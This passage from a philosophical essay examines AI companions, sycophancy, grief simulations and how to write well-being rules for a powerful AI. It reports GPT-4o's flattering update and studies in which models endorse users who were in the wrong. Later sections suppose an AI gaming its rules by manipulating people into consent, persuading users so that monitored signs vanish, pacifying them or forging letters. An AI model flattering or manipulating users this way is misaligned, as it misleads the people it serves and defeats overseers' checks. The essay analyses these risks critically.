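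Even disclosing an illusion protects followers less than it seems to. The disciples believed in nirvana until the Buddha told them it was a conjured city, and they now believe in buddhahood on his word too. A fraud could repeat this indefinitely, dissolving each city once his followers had rested and promising a treasure further along the road. Each confession would make him look more honest, and his followers could test the next promise only by following him further.

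## AI companions, flattery and simulations of the dead

Hundreds of millions of people have used companion chatbots, which offer one kind of simulated well-being by writing replies in the character of a friend, a partner or sometimes a relative who has died. Unlike people in the experience machine, their users don't float in a tank, and they generally know they are talking to a program.

### How a companion works

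Suppose Ruth signs up for an AI companion called Theo. The company gives a description of Theo's personality to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. The model writes what such a character might say. The software also stores facts about Ruth, so Tuesday's messages can include a question about how Monday's interview went.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how the features of an AI companion reinforce one another. The companion costs little or nothing and is available at any hour. People tell it more about themselves because it doesn't judge them and usually affirms what they say. This disclosure strengthens the relationship and makes them rely on the companion more.

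Ruth doesn't need a special app for this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship.

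A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than its manner. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to a person's earlier conversations and found that this made little difference to most outcomes. Even when chatbots remembered nothing, people rated warm ones as more personalised than cold ones, by 13 points out of 100. Ruth could therefore feel that Theo knows her even if the program has stored nothing about her.

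### Training a model to please

A chatbot may agree with people because its makers told it to, but it can also learn to do so in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the company scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends partly on whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

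For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the new score and some other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The company doesn't say how much each change contributed.

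The usual tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test for flattery, went ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

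Users who clicked thumbs-up presumably liked the answers, and OpenAI took this as evidence that the answers were good for them. The model could therefore learn to flatter users without anyone at the company wanting it to.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Flattery extends beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version, released in 2025, they describe testing the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

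To test what flattery does to people, the researchers then asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

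The effects were larger in an experiment in which 804 people read about someone else's quarrel and imagined it was their own. The flattering reply raised their sense of being right by two points and lowered their willingness to make amends by about one and a half.

We can't tell from these differences how much harm the flattery did, because the other chatbot told people they were wrong, and that criticism may have made them more apologetic. A third group that talked to a neutral chatbot, or to none, would have helped to separate the two effects. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they later apologised.

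Even so, the experiments suggest how flattery could mislead Ruth when she knows that Theo is a machine. Participants called the flattering and critical chatbots "objective" and "fair" about equally often. The flattering chatbot's replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. If Ruth has quarrelled with her sister, Theo could leave her wrong about her own part in the quarrel and less likely to ring her sister.

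Nozick's objection applies here, because Ruth is mistaken about a real relationship and may fail to repair it. The Buddhist would add that Ruth will want more praise because it is pleasant, and that it encourages her to defend a self that is always right. Both objections suggest that Theo should sometimes disagree with her.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The review also mentions a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion improved more in emotional and general well-being than students without one. But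 the other students don't seem to have been given an alternative activity, so having something new to do may explain part of the improvement.

Longer comparisons with other activities are less encouraging. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted with another first-year student, texted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to PsyPost, Sam had instructions to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging, and people in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, while Sam did no better than the journal.

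The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li accepts that people feel better just after talking to a chatbot, but told 404 Media that making people happy for a moment "is not that hard", and compared it to eating candy.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 people and asked half to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and half to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on the separate questionnaire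 about social health.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is the largest of these loneliness studies to come from a chatbot's maker. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could account for both changes.

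People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. These links were small. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't set how long people chatted, so loneliness may have led people to chat more.

The conditions they did assign had mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though heavy use removed the advantage. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. A more intimate chatbot therefore does not necessarily do more harm.

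Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 participants through four weeks of conversations and found no benefit to emotional or social health from a warm chatbot compared with a cold one. The differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. People who discussed their emotions did slightly worse than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

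A companion probably cheers people up briefly but does little for an ordinary adult's loneliness over a month. Most of these participants chatted for ten minutes a day or less because they were asked to, so the results are weak evidence about people who have nobody else to talk to. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes companions as highly useful to isolated people, but also warns that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people without much human support.

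### Liking Theo and craving him

Ruth might look forward to talking to Theo every evening without craving it. She would be closer to craving if she opened the app more often while enjoying it less, became angry when it was slow, or kept returning after deciding to stop. Counting her hours can't distinguish these cases, since people also spend many hours on things they love.

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether wanting and liking separate, a distinction Berridge drew in his work on rats. They took an openly available language model and added a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity while it writes. By changing the vector's strength, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, expressed interest in the person and claimed to have feelings and experiences. Participants talked to their chatbot for five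 to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to like the cold chatbots more. But people with warm chatbots were on average 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month. Their wish to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger, while they felt less and less understood.

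Not everyone followed this pattern. The largest group, 45% of participants, came to both like and want their chatbot more, as happens in many good friendships. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a warm chatbot, one more person will come to want it more while liking it less. People found the warmest chatbot off-putting, so it was not the riskiest. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

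The main measure of wanting was sadness at parting, and it rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. A psychologist might call this ordinary fondness, but the Buddha would be more suspicious, since he traced grief over a lost pleasure to craving. On that view, nearly everyone craves nearly everything they enjoy, so the finding gives Ruth no special reason to avoid Theo. The 23% are better evidence for a Buddhist, because their wanting grew as their pleasure declined.

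Guingrich and Graziano's study provides evidence against the idea that companions are especially good at producing craving. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the people who had chatted with Replika said they had kept using it, while 62% of the people who had played word games said they had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano asked people what they had done, whereas Kirk and colleagues mostly asked about feelings and intentions. But the result comes from 130 people and one app, and word games may be unusually hard to give up.

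Another result from that study could point towards craving. After one and two weeks, people using Replika had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than people playing word games. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this desire as a wish to connect with other people, which would be encouraging. But the study's questions didn't mention other people, so participants may have wanted more of Replika.

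A better test would give people free access to a companion after a trial ends and record how often they use it. Each week, researchers would ask them how much they enjoy it and whether they would like to use it less. If many people kept using it even though they didn't enjoy it and wanted to use it less, that would be craving. Fang and colleagues asked about compulsive use and found little of it. After the first week, the average score was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1.

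### What Ruth still lacks when she knows

Ruth knows that Theo is a program, whereas in the tank she believes that she has a friend, so Nozick would have much less to object to in her beliefs about Theo. Her actions are also real, since she types the messages and can act on the replies.

But Theo can't give Ruth what a friend would. The psychologist Nicholas Epley says in a Fortune article (2026) that people don't get "that sense of being known by another person" from a chatbot, because there is nothing there. If he is right, Ruth can't do Theo any good either. She might comfort him after he describes a bad day, but this wouldn't help him, because he never had the day he describes. Chalmers's defence of virtual worlds doesn't cover Ruth's friendship with Theo, because the friends people make in those worlds are other people.

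One could reply that a reader who cries over a novel also knows that its characters don't exist, and we don't say that she has lost contact with reality. Ruth might enjoy Theo as a kind of interactive fiction, which seems harmless if she treats him as fiction. But she may also ask him, as she couldn't ask a novel, whether to leave her job or forgive her sister, and take his approval as the opinion of someone who has thought about her.

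It may also be hard to keep treating Theo as fiction. Kirk and colleagues gave people warm chatbots, and after a month those people rated them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Their belief that AI systems are really conscious also rose by 5 points, although most people still thought that they are not. If some future companion were conscious, Ruth would have company, and Nozick's objection would be weaker. But a month of friendly conversation is no evidence that a companion is conscious, since the researchers changed people's opinions just by adjusting the chatbot's manner.

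Li's finding that a random student relieved loneliness more than Sam did supports only the claim that other people are good for how we feel. Any hedonist can accept that, so the finding doesn't favor Nozick. If a later version of Sam relieved loneliness just as well, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer the student, but Nozick would still care whether the lonely person was in contact with someone real.

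### Who finds chatbots good company?

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports two studies by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. The first surveyed 675 students of East Asian or European descent in Canada, and the second surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. The researchers asked participants how much they would enjoy talking with a chatbot and how they would feel if someone else bonded with one.

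Students of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable about other people's bonds with chatbots than students of European descent were. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy the conversation more than those born there. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive than Americans. Folk and his colleagues explain this partly by anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, on which Chinese participants scored highest and Americans lowest. Familiarity with the technology didn't fully account for the differences.

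The researchers compared people by ancestry, birthplace and country, and many people in China and Japan are not Buddhists, so the results should not be read as a Buddhist verdict on companions. Folk and his colleagues mention old animistic religions, which find spirits in natural things. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation, and names both Shinto and Buddhism as traditions in which people live alongside such spirits. But finding a spirit in a machine is very different from the Buddhist doctrine that no lasting self exists even in a person. Someone who holds that doctrine could be relaxed about Theo and still think Ruth was clinging to him.

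The pattern may not be stable. Yam and colleagues note that some earlier studies found people in the East more positive about machines, while others found the opposite. Folk's participants also only imagined a conversation, and might have felt differently after having one.

### Talking to a dead parent

Some companies will build an AI companion from a dead person's messages and recordings. A model uses samples of the person's writing to produce new messages in the same style, and other software can imitate the person's voice.

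Suppose Ruth's mother died last spring, a month after they had argued. Ruth uploads ten years of messages to a program that simulates her mother, then tells it she is sorry. The program replies, spelling words as her mother did, that there was never anything to forgive.

Ruth knows that her mother is dead and, unlike Kisā Gotamī, isn't looking for a cure. But she could still come to believe falsely that her mother forgave her. If she had found an old letter saying so, her mother would have written it and meant it, whereas nobody meant the simulation's reply. That reply is at best a guess about what her mother would have said, and a model that has learned to please its users is likely to produce a forgiving one.

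A friend of her mother's could also tell Ruth that her mother would have forgiven her. But the friend would be speaking from memory, in her own voice, and could say she wasn't sure. The simulation leaves out this uncertainty because it speaks as the mother. After a year of conversations with the simulation, Ruth may find it hard to remember which kind words her mother really said.

The Buddhist is more concerned about what the conversations do to Ruth's longing. Grief can closely resemble craving. In 2008 the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor and her colleagues published brain scans of 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer. When the women saw reminders of her, those with severe and persistent grief showed activity in the nucleus accumbens, the region where the German patient had his electrodes. The more they yearned for her, the stronger the activity was. The study was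 small, and activity in this region doesn't show whether the women were enjoying the reminders or wanting something more from them. Still, the finding makes it easy to imagine a mourner who opens the app repeatedly and is sadder each time.

Grief researchers don't generally think mourners have to cut their ties with the dead. Many people talk to a photograph or keep up a parent's traditions for decades without harm. A Buddhist need not object to this either, since Ruth can love her mother and think of her every day without demanding that she come back. The simulation becomes a problem if it lets her put off accepting the death instead of helping her live with it.

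There is little evidence on this. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of them to imitate the person who had died. The mourners generally described the chatbots as helpful, but they had chosen to use them, and the study had no comparison group of similar mourners who had not. To learn more, researchers would have to follow both groups for a year or two and measure how their yearning changed.

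Until then, the four conditions drawn from the Buddhist stories of illusions give some guidance. A one-evening simulation that let Ruth say what she had not said and then say goodbye might meet them. A monthly subscription would probably fail them, because the company earns more the longer she grieves. Ending it could also hurt. If people were sad to lose a chatbot they had known for four weeks, Ruth might feel she was losing her mother again.

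Nozick and the Buddhist could still disagree about particular mourners. Imagine that Ruth talks to a simulation of her dead mother every Sunday for twenty years. She is calm about it and would not mind if it stopped, but she gradually comes to treat its opinions as her mother's. Her brother never forgets that a program makes up every word, but he can't stop checking it at work and in the middle of the night. Nozick would worry more about Ruth, and the Buddhist would worry more about her brother.

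### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion for a human being, the operator must say clearly that the companion is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express thoughts of suicide. It must remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. An earlier version would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

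China's rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with dependence more directly. It barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social contact or inducing dependence, and required them to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited services that simulate the relatives of elderly users.

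The duty to disclose protects people from the plainest form of deception, but it does not help Ruth, who has always known what Theo is. She also would not learn from the disclosure that Theo may have been trained to take her side. Time limits address craving only roughly, since her brother could check the simulation forty times a day without reaching two hours. The draft's ban on simulated relatives would have stopped some harmful habits, but it would also have stopped an elderly widower who wanted just one evening to say goodbye to a copy of his wife.

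## Each objection written as a rule for an AI

Theo can only write messages to Ruth, but suppose a company builds a much more capable AI, tells it to raise people's well-being, and lets it use simulation or stimulation to do so. The company would want to stop the AI from putting people in the tank while still allowing some comforts, so it would have to turn the two objections into instructions the AI could follow.

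The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this problem well known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a very powerful AI that is given the final goal of making us happy and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. He called this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI does what the instruction literally asks for, but in a way nobody wanted. Bostrom could rely on his readers to find the electrodes horrible, but anyone who writes a better instruction has to state what is wrong with them, since a carefully adjusted electrode helps some patients.

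### What developers ask of their models now

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now, and not to encourage reliance or heavy use that isn't in their interest. It accepts any reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to become a programmer probably isn't. If a person turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. We don't go back to good friends "because we feel a compulsion to", and Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only for the good it does them.

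Claude should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to love an unwanted present. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create a false belief that someone hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Misleading emphasis and technically true statements can both be deceptive. Fiction is not deceptive if both sides know it is fiction. Another company may have Claude play a character with a different name, but the character must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

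OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to understand what people intend and value, because instructions don't cover every situation. Human agency is one of the five values in the new version. Supporting it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

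Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes a model can make, which are aiming for a person's immediate approval and privately deciding what she "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI wants the model to help her think instead, for instance before she sends an angry email, and not to treat its prediction of her decision as one she has already made.

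One of the new examples is about craving, though OpenAI doesn't use the word. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate pudding, the model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he does. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask.

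These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

Nozick would recognise more of his own concern in the two documents than a Buddhist would, since both call for honesty and protect people's ability to act for themselves. Anthropic's remark about compulsion comes close to the craving-and-ignorance objection, but its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The leper's reliance on his pit of embers might pass that test, because his illness has affected his judgement as well as his skin.

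### The two rules

The contact-and-agency rule forbids the AI from making people feel better by deceiving them or acting in their place. The craving-and-ignorance rule forbids it from making people feel better in ways that increase their craving or deepen their ignorance.

Both rules limit how the AI may pursue well-being, and they would do harm if the AI treated them as goals. An AI told to give Ruth as much contact with reality as possible might read her the worst reviews of her novel and take away her dishwasher. An AI told to reduce her craving as far as possible might remove everything she enjoys, since on the Buddhist account craving depends on feeling. If the rules are only limits, the AI can leave Ruth alone when it has no permissible way to help.

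The contact-and-agency rule should be read as covering false beliefs that the AI relies on but didn't create. Otherwise a company could profit from a user's mistake by keeping quiet about it. The rule also can't forbid every replacement of human action, since a dishwasher replaces washing-up without making anyone's life worse. It has to protect the actions that are part of what the person wants. Ruth wants to write a novel, not just to own one, and nobody else can be a friend to her sister on her behalf.

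In the craving-and-ignorance rule, "ignorance" has its Buddhist meaning, so not knowing the capital of Peru doesn't count.

### What the AI would have to observe

To follow the contact-and-agency rule, the AI must know what Ruth believes, whether it is true and which things she wants to do herself. Some of this is easy to find out. The AI has the facts about Theo, so it can ask Ruth now and then whether she believes he is a person and whether she believes anyone is upset when she doesn't write. It can check the record of drafts to see who wrote the sentences in her novel. It can also ask how often she sees friends and whether she has rung her sister since the quarrel.

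The answers are only proxies for what the rule is about. For example, Ruth may see fewer friends because she has flu. The AI also can't know what her sister is thinking, so it may not know whether an encouraging remark about the quarrel is true. If it doesn't, it can at least tell Ruth so.

Craving is harder to observe, because no single behaviour shows it. The AI could look for use that rises while enjoyment stays flat, failed attempts to cut down, anger at short delays, and a habit of reopening the app moments after closing it. Each sign can mislead. For example, a pianist preparing for an exam may use a teaching app more and enjoy it less, but still be doing what she means to do. Failed attempts to cut down are better evidence, because the person has set the limit and the AI doesn't have to decide how much use is too much.

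The AI could use forecasts to test a small part of what Buddhists mean by ignorance. Before a conversation with Theo, Ruth predicts how satisfied she will feel the next day, out of 10, and the next day she rates how satisfied she feels. If she predicts 9 and reports 5 for a month, she is overestimating what Theo can do for her. But accurate forecasts wouldn't show that she is awakened, since a gloomy cynic's forecasts would be accurate too. Her ratings also can't show whether she believes in a lasting self, though like most people she probably does.

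Both rules require the AI to watch people, and the craving-and-ignorance rule requires it to watch them more closely and for longer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that, under the new Model Spec, models should use context and memory proportionately and with respect for privacy. An AI that checked Ruth's moods, delays and failed resolutions every day might violate that guideline to protect her. It would also collect the information it needed to make her crave more if the company changed the AI's instructions.

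### An invented example: three users over four weeks

The following figures are invented. Three people use the same AI companion for four weeks and rate their mood out of 10 at the start and end.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Rises from 5 to 7 | Rises from 5 to 8 | Stays at 7 |
| Daily use | Steady at 25 minutes | Rises from 20 to 140 minutes | Steady at 30 minutes |
| Failed attempts to cut down | None | Three | None |
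| Evenings with friends each week | Three throughout | Down from three to one | Two throughout |
| Believes the companion is | A program | A program | A human being |

Judged by mood alone, B is the company's greatest success, with the highest final score and the largest gain. If the company trained its AI companion on these scores, it would reinforce whatever the companion did with B, and the companion would soon treat A and C the same way. OpenAI had a similar problem when it rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

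If B's use grew evenly, he spent about 37 hours with the companion over the four weeks, 28 more than if he had kept to 20 minutes a day. He tried to stop this three times and failed. The craving-and-ignorance rule therefore applies to him, even if he gave his 8 sincerely.

It is less clear whether the contact-and-agency rule applies to B. He knows what the companion is, so nobody is deceiving him. But he sees his friends less, and the companion may have taken their place. The AI would have to find out whether he is turning down invitations or two of his friends have moved away.

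The craving-and-ignorance rule doesn't apply to C, who is calm, has no urge to open the app and wouldn't mind losing it. C does believe that a program is a person, but that isn't ignorance in the Buddhist sense. The contact-and-agency rule does apply, because C enjoys being known by someone who doesn't exist. Even if the company showed C an honest notice on the first day and C forgot it, the AI would still have to correct the mistake. The correction might lower C's mood from 7 to 4, so an AI judged by C's mood would have a reason to say nothing.

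Going by the table, A's use breaks neither rule, but the table may leave something out. If A has quarrelled with his brother and the companion has flattered him about it, he may now be wrong about his brother even though every figure in his column looks healthy.

One could defend the mood score by saying that four weeks is too short, and that a company measuring mood for a year would notice if B were lonely and miserable by the third month. But his mood might stay at 8 for years, and then the score would never reveal a problem. The craving-and-ignorance rule would then need a different justification. B's three attempts to cut down provide one that non-Buddhists can take seriously too.

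### What a powerful AI could do within the rules

An AI that is good at finding ways to raise mood will also be good at finding ones that a rule doesn't quite forbid. This can happen without malice, because if the company rewards improvements in mood and blocks some of the ways to produce them, training will favour the ways that remain.

Suppose the AI introduces Ruth to real people who like the novel she wrote, and delivers their messages at unpredictable times to keep her checking. She answers every message herself. The contact-and-agency rule doesn't clearly forbid any of this, but the craving-and-ignorance rule does. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, the Buddhist philosopher Hershock (2025) argues that digital platforms already work roughly this way. They infer what matters to people from what holds their attention, and use this to shape what people want next. In his view, they do this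 without coercion, through "algorithmically reinforced craving".

Hershock also connects craving with agency. He argues that people who can't control their attention can't freely form intentions, and that choice then can't be separated from compulsion. If so, a defender of Nozick could object to Ruth's messages after all, because a woman who can't stop checking her phone is not fully directing her own day. The two rules would then lead to the same answer about compulsion, but they would still differ about someone who craves but keeps control.

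The contact-and-agency rule also has to allow deception that people agree to, or it would forbid fiction and games. That gives the AI a reason to seek agreement. It could talk to Ruth about the tank every evening for a year, tell her only true things, and save the best arguments for nights when she is lonely. Once she signed, an AI that had learned to treat consent as permission would conclude that the rule no longer forbade the tank. Anthropic's constitution offers some protection, since it counts selective emphasis as deceptive and forbids persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. But someone would have to notice a pattern spread over several hundred conversations. It would be safer not to count consent that the AI has sought for its own purposes, and to have a person with nothing to gain ask Ruth instead.

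Persuasion can defeat the craving-and-ignorance rule too. If the companion convinces B that two hours and twenty minutes a day is fine, he will stop trying to cut down, and his record will show no more failed attempts, just as it would if he had recovered. The company would need measures that the AI can't influence, such as interviews by someone outside the company and an occasional week without the app.

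Now suppose the AI uses drugs or electrodes to pacify people until they want nothing. They feel no urges, make no failed attempts to cut down and are never angry at a delay, so by every sign on the list they have stopped craving. A Buddhist would reply that apathy isn't freedom and that these people remain as ignorant as before, which is also her reply to the implant that removes craving. But the AI observes only the signs, not freedom, so it wouldn't detect the problem.

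Read literally, the contact-and-agency rule might also allow pacification. The AI has deceived nobody, and it hasn't replaced anyone's action, because nobody wants to do anything anymore. The rule should therefore forbid removing people's own action as well as replacing it. It would then clearly rule out pacification, and the AI could detect a breach by noticing that people no longer started anything.

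The craving-and-ignorance rule also permits some deceptions. Suppose Ruth can't stop thinking about an argument with her mother, and the AI shows her a forged letter in which her mother forgives her. Her craving ends that night and never comes back, and a mistake about a letter is not the kind of ignorance that concerns Buddhists. Someone who wants to forbid the forgery has to use the contact-and-agency rule.

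### An adult who wants to plug in

Suppose Ruth has read Nozick, has nobody who depends on her, and still asks the AI to put her in the 1989 tank for the rest of her life. Nobody has spent the past year trying to persuade her.

In the tank, Ruth will be wrong about nearly everything, but she has agreed to that, so the AI would not be deceiving her by Anthropic's definition. It would still be taking over her actions. But overruling the most important decision she has ever made would be a strange way to protect her agency, and Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives.

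Once Ruth is in the tank, she can't change her mind, because she won't remember entering it. The AI would be relying for forty years on what she wanted one afternoon. Nozick's earlier version handles this problem better because it includes a break every two years. The breaks distracted people who answered surveys, but they would be a useful safeguard in a real machine. Ruth would come out, learn where she had been, and spend some weeks at home before anyone asked whether she wanted to go back. The contact-and-agency rule could allow the tank on those terms without treating it as a good way to live.

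If the tank increases Ruth's craving, the other rule forbids it whatever she says. This seems harsh, and Buddhist texts give it little support. The Buddha argues with Māgaṇḍiya about pleasure, but he doesn't have Māgaṇḍiya's pleasures taken away. A milder rule would let the AI refuse to provide the tank but not let it stop Ruth from finding one elsewhere. But if the AI is so powerful that nobody else can build a tank, its refusal has the same effect as a ban.

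The AI could offer Ruth a trial. She would spend a weekend in the tank, wait a month before the next visit, and record how much she enjoyed each one and how long she wanted the next to be. If she asked for longer and longer visits while her enjoyment stayed the same, the AI could show her the record. The Model Spec allows a model to raise such considerations and then leave the decision to the user. The trial wouldn't satisfy a strict Buddhist, since Ruth might study the record carefully and go in anyway, but it would let her learn something about her craving while she could still act on it.

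### People who reject either view

A Christian widow might tell the AI that she expects to see her husband again. Buddhists deny that anyone has a lasting self, so by their standards a comforting reply about his immortal soul would deepen her ignorance, and the full craving-and-ignorance rule would forbid it. Few people would accept a company imposing one religion's view of the self on followers of another.

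The contact-and-agency rule causes less trouble here. The AI doesn't know whether there is a heaven, but it can talk about her faith without claiming it is true. Anthropic similarly allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without claiming that tarot works.

A fairer version of the Buddhist rule would leave out the doctrine and forbid the AI to strengthen wants that a person would like to be rid of, or to profit from her repeated mistakes about how much something will satisfy her. A Christian or an atheist could accept this, and it still covers B. But it doesn't cover Omar, who cheerfully craves a larger audience for every book, even though a Buddhist thinks that something is wrong with his life. The company could let Buddhist users ask for the full rule, much as the man in OpenAI's example asked for help with sweets.

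Not everyone values authenticity, either. Many of the people Weijers surveyed said they should accept a much more enjoyable life among imitations of people they liked. They could fairly ask why the AI should protect contact with reality that they don't want. The ban on deception is still easy to justify to them, because someone who doesn't know she is being deceived can't say whether she minds. Protecting a person's own action is harder to justify. If Ruth's neighbour enjoys feeling like a novelist and doesn't care who writes the book, the AI can let her make that choice, as long as she knows she is making it.

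Anthropic tries to avoid taking sides by appealing to humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be good for someone. It says people generally see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. People probably do agree about flattery. The appeal helps less with isolation, since some Buddhist monks and Christian hermits have chosen to live alone and many people admire them. Hershock would rather have many ethical traditions contribute to AI than have one system govern it everywhere. Letting people choose their own protections would be one way to include those traditions.

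A person who can choose a protection can usually also switch it off. Mowshowitz points out that a user can explicitly override many of the Model Spec's principles, those OpenAI places at "user level". In the example of the sweets, the man only has to confirm that he wants the pudding. B would confirm every evening. The woman with the thalamic electrode asked her family to limit her access to it and then demanded it back, and asking her each time whether she was sure would not have helped. People like B might do better if they could decide in advance how hard a limit should be to remove. On Sunday morning, B could set a limit that takes a full day to change. He would still be the one deciding, but not in the middle of a conversation.

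### Could an AI use skilful means?

An AI forbidden to deceive anyone could not conjure the city for the exhausted travellers, at least not as the guide does. Someone who finds this rule too strict might allow illusions that meet the four conditions drawn from the Buddhist stories.

An AI could meet some of these conditions more reliably than a human teacher. A company could program the AI to end an illusion on Friday and tell the person the truth on Saturday. It could also give an outside auditor a copy of the plan, which nobody had in the guide's case. Showing that the illusion was reducing craving would be much harder, because the AI's only evidence would be the signs that B's companion could manipulate.

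The hardest condition to meet is that whoever offers the illusion sees clearly and seeks no gain from it. The AI's maker may earn more the longer people stay, as with the monthly subscription to a simulation of a dead parent. Even if the maker is a charity, training can give a model habits that nobody intended, and a model that had learned to please people might classify its flattery as beneficial. If Keown is right that only buddhas and very advanced bodhisattvas may break the rules in this way, the AI would have to show that it was one of them, though no benchmark measures whether it is.

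Another reason Anthropic gives for strictness is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The father at the burning house, by contrast, lied once, to his own children. If people knew that an AI lied whenever it thought a lie would help them, a frightened patient could no longer take comfort when it told her that her scan was clear.

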